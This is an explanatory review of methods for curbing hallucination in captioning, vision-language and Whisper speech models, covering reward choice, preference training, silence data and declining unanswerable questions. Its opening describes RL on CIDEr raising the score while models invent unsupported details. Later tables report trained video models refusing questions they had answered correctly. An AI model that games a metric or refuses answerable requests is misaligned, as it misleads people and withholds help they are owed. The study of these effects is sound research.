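The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the reward measures. Captioning systems have often been trained to maximize CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. Dai and colleagues found that this training raised the captioning model VinVL's CIDEr score from 129.3 to 140.4. It also raised CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention an object not in the image, from 10.0% to 10.9% on familiar kinds of images and from 21.2% to 32.1% on unfamiliar ones. Another model, OFA, began to add unsupported details, such as a mirror on top of a chest of drawers. A caption can score well on CIDEr despite a wrong detail if it mentions enough of the right things, so guessing often raises the score.

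PARENT is a more suitable reward because it checks the text against the table as well as the reference. Rebuffel and colleagues, in their reinforcement learning study, have the model write two texts for each table, one by sampling and one by always taking the most likely token. The reward is the difference between their scores:

*r* = PARENT(sampled text) − PARENT(most likely text)

loss = *γ* · [−*r* · log p(sampled text)] + (1 − *γ*) · (log loss on the target)

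Training makes the sampled text more probable if it scores higher and less probable if it scores lower. The ordinary log loss keeps the sentences readable. With *γ* at 0.9987, PARENT scores rose a lot, but the text became much less fluent and BLEU fell to less than half of what earlier systems had achieved. Rebuffel and colleagues settled on a *γ* of 0.9.

On WikiBio, precision then rose from 78.7 to 80.0 and recall from 45.2 to 46.6. The average length also rose, from 19.2 to 19.8 words, so the model clearly did not improve by writing less. But the gains are small, and PARENT was both the reward and the evaluation metric. Human judges found 72.6% of the sentences factual, against 58.3% for an earlier system with a different reward. They did not rate the same model before the extra training, so their ratings do not show what the PARENT reward changed.

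PARENT does not penalise easily guessed details, which matters more when it is used as a reward, because training can then encourage such guesses. PARENT is also unreliable for tables about several people. In a basketball report, a sentence saying James Harden scored 20 points could be rated highly if any player in the game had scored 20.

### Weighting words by how much they depend on the image

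Shen and colleagues change how much each word counts in training. They compare the probability of a word given the real image with its probability given a version almost completely covered in noise:

*d* = (p(word | image) − p(word | noisy image)) / the larger of the two probabilities

A value near 1 means that the image makes the word much more likely, and a value near −1 means that it makes the word much less likely. A softmax function then turns these values into weights:

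loss = −sum of [exp(*τw*) / sum of exp(*τw*) over all words] · log p(word | words so far, image)

The first version emphasises words that depend on the image by setting *w* to *d* where *d* is positive and to zero elsewhere. The second emphasises words that the image makes less likely by setting *w* to −*d* where *d* is negative and to zero elsewhere. One might expect the first version to improve grounding. The table shows CHAIRs for five experiments, with recall in brackets.

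| Model and number of training examples | Ordinary training | Emphasis on words the image makes more likely | Emphasis on words the image makes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 | 54.2% (78.3%) | 56.8% (78.6%) | 51.2% (78.4%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 | 57.0% (78.7%) | 52.2% (79.3%) | 48.8% (77.6%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 | 54.6% (77.3%) | 52.4% (77.8%) | 51.0% (76.6%) |
| PaliGemma-3b, 23,000 | 51.0% (76.3%) | 52.8% (79.1%) | 47.8% (74.4%) |
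| Bunny-8B, 71,000 | 44.4% (74.4%) | 44.0% (75.9%) | 40.4% (73.5%) |

Shen and colleagues conclude that emphasising image-dependent words increases hallucination, but hallucination rose in only two of the five experiments. The emphasis helped the models mention more of the real objects in all five.

Emphasising the words that the image makes less likely lowered CHAIRs in all five experiments, and the answers stayed about the same length. But recall fell in four of them. Most of the emphasised words do not name objects, so the model gets less practice at naming what is in the image, and CHAIR counts only object names. The model seems to have become more cautious about naming objects rather than better at using the image.

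Even the size of the effect is doubtful. When Shen and colleagues left out a random 20% of the 150,000 examples and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in the ordinary way, CHAIRs fell from 57.0% to 50.4%, most of the way to the 48.8% they got with the new weights. Every result comes from a single training run, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

### Showing the model what not to write

Log loss has no examples of text that the model should avoid. Preference training adds them by pairing a better answer about an image with a worse one. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises:

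loss = −log σ(*β* · *Δ*)

*Δ* = log [p(better answer) / p(worse answer)] − the same quantity for the model before this training

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the loss reacts to *Δ*. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer more than it used to.

Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, applied DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B using 8,386 published pairs of answers. For a second version, two other models checked whether the better answer really was better grounded, and a third repaired some of those that failed. This version also demands a larger gap when the worse answer contains serious errors:

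loss = −log σ(*β* · [*Δ* − *λ* · severity])

| Measure | Original model | DPO | Checked pairs and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs on Object HalBench | 53.00% | 37.67% | 36.00% |
| CHAIRi on Object HalBench | 15.72% | 11.98% | 10.41% |
| Hallucination score on AMBER | 35.90 | 25.20 | 25.50 |
| Visual content covered on AMBER | 51.70 | 49.90 | 49.60 |
| F-score on yes/no questions (POPE) | 84.18 | 83.88 | 83.87 |

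Plain DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The severity term can hardly have mattered. Severity is at most 1, *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1, so the term shifts the number inside σ by at most 0.05, which changes the size of a training step by at most about 5%. The small remaining differences may come from the checked pairs or from chance, since Alqahtani and colleagues trained each version only once. The checking was also lenient, because a pair needed only one judge's approval, and 93% passed.

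The models' answers did leave out slightly more, as coverage on AMBER fell by about 4%. But the hallucination score fell by almost 30%, so these omissions are unlikely to explain most of the gain. Alqahtani and colleagues don't report answer lengths, which would help settle this.

Preference training did not improve the models' overall score on the yes/no questions, which ask whether a particular object is in the image. Their "yes" answers were correct slightly more often, but they missed more of the objects that were there. The models had become better at leaving invented objects out of their descriptions, but not at telling whether an object was present. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues, in their study of covered objects, that LLaVA often has the relevant visual information but fails to use it when it writes.

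## Can a model be taught to output nothing when the input holds nothing?

If a speech recogniser invents text over silence because it has seen too few silent recordings with an empty target, adding some is the obvious fix. NVIDIA did this for Canary-1B-v2, mainly to counter any tendency to invent text that the model might have picked up from Whisper's transcripts. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* describes 36,000 hours of audio without speech, about 2% of the training data, with an empty target for every recording. The developers took these recordings from those Granary's filters had set aside, so they did not have to collect or label anything new.

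Canary, like Whisper, receives the language as part of its instructions. The developers gave each non-speech recording a random combination of languages, so that the model would learn to output nothing whichever language a user chose. Whisper probably wasn't trained this way, since its silent segments without text had a no-speech token in place of the language. Canary's filters may have mistaken some quiet speech for noise, in which case the empty targets would teach the model to skip quiet speech.

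The developers tested Canary on speech with added noise but report no test on audio without speech, so the effect of the 36,000 hours is unknown. They also list only speech recordings for the last round of training, which may have weakened what the model had learned about silence.

### Quieter models that miss real speech

Zolkepli tested two other models trained with non-speech audio, both versions of Whisper that the developer Mesolitica had adapted to Malay. The benchmark measures how often a model writes words when nobody is speaking. It also includes 6,267 clips in 83 languages in which a synthetic voice says one of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. A model that never writes anything would get a perfect score on the first test but transcribe none of these clips.

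| | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper turbo | Malay version of turbo | Whisper large-v2 | Malay version of large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words on silent clips | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% | 85.7% | 35.7% |
| Words on everyday sounds | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| Spoken stock phrases recovered | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% | 63.6% | 31.3% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
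| Character error rate, median of 58 languages | 7.5% | 7.8% | 125.9% | 9.7% | 105.1% |

The Malay version of turbo was by far the quietest model, but it missed most of the spoken phrases. It also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which a voice repeated a word several times. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned a general tendency to write nothing instead of learning to recognise silence. In support of this, adding two seconds of faint room noise before and after each phrase lowered the Malay model's recovery rate from 41.1% to 35.4%, while large-v3's rate fell by only about one point.

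However, the adaptation to Malay could explain much of the loss. A character error rate above 100% means a model makes more errors than there are characters to transcribe, so both Malay versions had become useless for most of the 58 languages. They would have missed many phrases in those languages even without training on silence. The Malay version of large-v2 also recovered the fewest phrases while still outputting words for most everyday sounds, which is hard to explain only by a tendency to output less text.

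### Adding recordings of the same phrases

Zolkepli's remedy is to train on recordings where "thanks for watching" is the wrong output and also on recordings of people saying it. If the phrase were always wrong in the training data, a model could lower its loss by never writing it. With both kinds of recording, the model has to use the audio to decide whether to write it.

To make such recordings, Zolkepli took the 3,882 entries on the list of invented phrases that had turned up at least twice and ran them through text-to-speech systems. The median entry was two words long. In many languages, one system used nearly the same voice for every clip, so Zolkepli added clips in other voices to prevent the model from learning one speaker's version of a phrase. Zolkepli kept a clip only if a recogniser could transcribe it and its length was plausible. This left 22,845 clips for training, in addition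 to the 6,267 for testing.

Zolkepli then retrained Whisper large-v3 in 33 ways, each with and without the spoken phrases. The rest of the data was the same in both versions: 27,868 clips of noise, music and silence with empty targets, 5,801 clips of Malay speech, and 2,514 clips of repeated words. Each empty target followed the usual language token, and only the transcript and the end marker counted towards the loss.

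In 30 of the 33 pairs, Zolkepli trained adapters, which leave the model's original weights *W* unchanged and add a small correction:

new weights = *W* + 2 · *B* · *A*

Training changes only *A* and *B*, two narrow matrices whose width, called the rank, ranged from 8 to 128. In the other three pairs, training changed all of the model's parameters.

In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of real voice-free clips for which the model invented words, by a median of 11.8 percentage points. It raised the share of spoken phrases recovered in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points. Errors across the 58 languages fell in 31 pairs. The models trained with spoken phrases usually invented words for fewer voice-free clips even though they had fewer empty targets in training. Each model trained on only 16,000 clips, so those with spoken phrases had about 7,600 empty targets and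 the others about 12,300.

The table shows the original model and three of the pairs. The character error rate is an average over languages, and a few very difficult languages raise it well above the median.

| Model | Words on real voice-free clips | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
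| Rank 8, without spoken phrases | 96.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% | 53.0% |
| Rank 8, with them | 69.5% | 79.0% | 3.4% | 44.9% |
| Rank 64, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Rank 64, with them | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Rank 128, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Rank 128, with them | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Zolkepli considers the rank-64 model with spoken phrases the best of the 66. It wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), while the original did so for 26. It was also better than the original at recognising the stock phrases when someone actually said them. But it still invented words on nearly half of the real voice-free clips, and its errors across the 58 languages rose by about a third. None of the 66 models matched the original on that multilingual test. Zolkepli does not know whether longer training would fix the multilingual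 errors or whether they come from the training data, in which most of the ordinary speech was Malay.

The rank-64 and rank-128 pairs in the table are also the only two in which the version without spoken phrases wrote less text for voice-free audio. Those two versions wrote less because they had also stopped transcribing much of the real speech.

Milder training avoided this but achieved less. In 30 pairs, both versions kept the English error rate at or below 4.0%, but the versions with spoken phrases still wrote words on 61% to 92% of the real voice-free clips. The original wrote words on 99.9% of them, but that rate doesn't represent ordinary audio, because Zolkepli had selected recordings on which large-v3 wrote words and a voice activity detector found no speech. Comparing the two versions in each pair is still fair, since both were tested on the same clips.

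The experiment does not show that the stock phrases themselves made the difference. Adding them also lowered the share of empty targets from 77% to 47% and introduced speech in dozens of languages to a mix that otherwise had little besides Malay. Ordinary short sentences in the same languages might have worked just as well, which a third version of each model could have tested. Zolkepli acknowledges that part of the gain in recovered phrases comes from better recognition of synthetic voices, because the same systems produced the training and test clips. Choosing the best of 66 models by their results on the test clips also probably makes that model look slightly better than it would on new clips.

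### Why the worse models had the lower loss

A developer who chose among these models by training loss would have picked the wrong ones. The adapter models trained without the spoken phrases had a median final loss of 0.322, compared with 0.621 for those trained with them. Of the 30 models trained without the phrases, 28 finished with a lower loss than every model trained with them.

The difference comes mostly from the share of empty targets, which are easy to predict because they contain only an end marker. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 on clips with an empty target and 1.1 on clips with speech:

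77% empty targets: 0.77 · 0.1 + 0.23 · 1.1 = 0.33

47% empty targets: 0.47 · 0.1 + 0.53 · 1.1 = 0.63

The same model would get almost exactly the two observed medians without changing. Losses are comparable only between models scored on the same mix of clips, and even then, Zolkepli found that they poorly predicted how many phrases a model would recover.

### Retraining three attention heads

A more targeted repair changes only the parts of Whisper that seem responsible. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts in the decoder of large-v3, which writes the text. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, units that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They switched off one head number at a time, across all layers, and counted how many of the 8,732 clips of city noise in UrbanSound8K still produced text.

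The speech recognition model normally produced text for 99.97% of the recordings without speech, and over half of those transcripts were just "so". Switching off attention heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the rate to 24.1%. The heads' effects did not add up, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together lowered the rate less than switching off head 1 alone. Switching off all three also raised the word error rate on clear English speech from 2.12% to 3.57%.

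Wang and colleagues therefore turned the heads back on and retrained only those three in each layer, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty targets. After five passes through the data, the model wrote text for 15.5% of the city noises, close to the 13.5% they measured for a CTC model. The word error rate on clear speech was 2.19%, almost unchanged. The number of inventions longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91.

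The training data contained no speech. When the researchers retrained the whole decoder on the same data for three passes, it produced text for only 0.01% of the noises, but its word error rate on speech was 100%, presumably because it had learned to output nothing for any input. When they trained only three heads, the rest of the decoder could still transcribe.

The 15.5% figure is probably optimistic, because the team used UrbanSound8K both to choose the heads and to test the result. The team also tested speech only on English audiobooks. On such recordings, most of Zolkepli's models trained without spoken phrases kept an error rate of about 3.5%, but they recovered 10 to 15 percentage points fewer stock phrases than the original model. Calm-Whisper could have a similar loss that its tests would not reveal.

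Zolkepli's results suggest that retraining attention alone is not enough. Adapters that changed only the attention layers did little to stop Whisper from writing words when there was no speech. With the spoken phrases in the data, these models still wrote words on 76% to 91% of the real voice-free clips. Adapters that also changed the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, lowered the range to 24% to 81% and did better in all 15 comparisons at the same rank and learning rate. A rank-8 adapter covering both kinds of layer beat a rank-64 adapter on attention alone, with less than a quarter as many trainable parameters.

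The two findings may not conflict, because the models were trained to do different things. Zolkepli's models had to learn when to write a phrase and when to leave it out, and the feed-forward layers may be needed for that distinction. Without the spoken phrases, including those layers made no consistent difference. Wang and colleagues only needed to make the model write less, and they trained heads they already knew had a strong effect on this. They also trained for much longer. The length of their recordings implies at least 100,000 clips over the five passes, compared with 16,000 in Zolkepli's runs, and after three passes their model still wrote text for 69.8% of the noises. Short city noises may also be easier than clips selected because Whisper had failed on them. Testing Calm-Whisper on Zolkepli's benchmark would settle much of this, but Wang and colleagues have not released the model.

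### Removing directions from the model's activity

The method in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* requires no training, because it only removes the directions in Whisper's internal activity that go with invented text. The researchers found these directions by applying singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to the decoder's activity on 1,200 clips of everyday sounds. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the decoder's state at one layer, the method replaces it with:

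new *h* = *h* − *α* · (part of *h* along the chosen directions)

For large-v3, the researchers used four directions in layer 28 of 32 and set *α* to 1, which completely removes the component along those directions. This mainly raises Whisper's no-speech probability, so the method helps only in programs that apply Whisper's silence threshold.

The default version acts only when the no-speech probability is above 0.05. The researchers also tested a version that acts on every recording, which suppresses more invented text but loses more speech. The table compares both versions with other repairs to large-v3, using city noises and clear English speech. Aparin and colleagues adjust the part of Whisper that processes audio, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks that part's activity into many features, few of which are active at once.

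| Repair | Noises with text, before | After | Word error rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off three heads | 99.97% | 24.10% | 2.12% | 3.57% |
| Retraining three heads | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Retraining the whole decoder | 99.97% | 0.01% | 2.12% | 100% |
| Adjusting audio features | 95.98% | 19.88% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Removing directions, above 0.05 only | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
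| Removing directions, always | 76.08% | 0.87% | 4.06% | 12.95% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers ran and scored Whisper differently, so the final rates can't be used to rank the repairs. Every repair made transcription at least slightly worse. Much of the increase in transcription errors in the last two rows comes from speech that Whisper now rejects as silence. The always-on version discarded 10.5% of the clear speech recordings, compared with 2.9% for the default version.

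Even a small rate of lost speech matters, because most recordings contain far more speech than silence. Suppose a recording has 950 segments with speech and 50 without. At the study's average rates for noise, the default version would remove about 22 of the 24 segments of invented text, but it would also delete about 27 segments of real speech. If both errors are equally bad, the method is worthwhile only when more than about 6% of the segments contain no speech. The researchers suggest keeping doubtful segments for a second check instead of deleting them, so that less speech is lost. Since a voice activity detector did almost as well without losing speech, the method is most useful where running a detector is not practical.

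### What to test on real input

Showing that a model has learned to output nothing when its input is empty requires testing the same model, with the same settings, on both empty and real input. The whole-decoder model that Wang and colleagues trained would score best in any comparison that used only noise.

The choice of real input matters too, because English audiobooks are about the easiest speech to transcribe. Aparin and colleagues also tested two Chinese collections, and the settings that raised the English word error rate from 2.1% to 3.7% raised the Chinese character error rates from about 10% to 60% and 66%. They attribute part of this to the sparse autoencoder, which had probably not learned from Chinese speech. Similarly, the Malay version of large-v2 has the same English error rate as large-v3, but in the median language it makes more errors than there are characters. A good test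 would include short phrases, speech surrounded by noise and every language the model is supposed to handle.

### Image and video models that learn to decline

A model that answers questions about images can do the equivalent of returning an empty transcript by saying that the image does not contain the answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) trained three models to decline, using questions from *MoHoBench* (2025), a benchmark of visual questions that cannot be answered from the picture. Before training, the models declined 14% to 35% of the 900 test questions. After ordinary training on 10,000 examples, they declined 88% to 95%. Results from preference training varied by method and model. With ORPO, the models declined 84% to 94% of the questions, while SimPO raised the rate by at most about six percentage points.

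The training seemed to do no harm. None of the trained models refused to describe any of the 176 test images, and their accuracy on a general benchmark did not change measurably. But asking what is in an image is an easy test because every image allows some answer, just as audiobooks are an easy test for a Whisper model taught to stay silent. A harder test would ask specific questions, similar to the unanswerable ones, about images that do contain the answer. Suresh and colleagues did not include one. Some versions also declined to answer and then attempted an answer anyway, in up to a third of their replies.

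In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested models on specific questions and found a trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and still answering answerable ones. They trained three video models on 30,000 answerable questions and 30,000 unanswerable ones, such as a question about the breed of a cat in a video without a cat. They then measured how many unanswerable questions each model newly declined, and how many answerable questions it declined that it had previously answered correctly.

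| Model and training | Unanswerable questions newly declined | Correct answers lost to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, ordinary training | 66% | 50% |
| Video-LLaVA, preference training | 59% | 14% |
| VideoChat2, ordinary training | 85% | 25% |
| VideoChat2, preference training | 71% | 9% |
| VLM-RLAIF, ordinary training | 67% | 10% |
| VLM-RLAIF, preference training | 64% | 8% |

After ordinary training, Video-LLaVA refused to answer half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Preference training reduced this to 14% and lowered its score on unanswerable questions by only seven points, so the trade-off depends heavily on the training method. An instruction alone was not a substitute for training. When Yoon and colleagues told VLM-RLAIF to say so if a video did not contain the answer, it declined only 6% of the unanswerable questions.

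Half of the training questions were answerable, so a lack of examples with answers cannot explain the lost answers. But the answerable questions came from a different dataset than the unanswerable ones, and the models may have learned to recognise the style of the unanswerable questions instead of checking the video. Zolkepli's approach suggests preventing this by asking the same question about the cat's breed for two videos, only one of which shows a cat.
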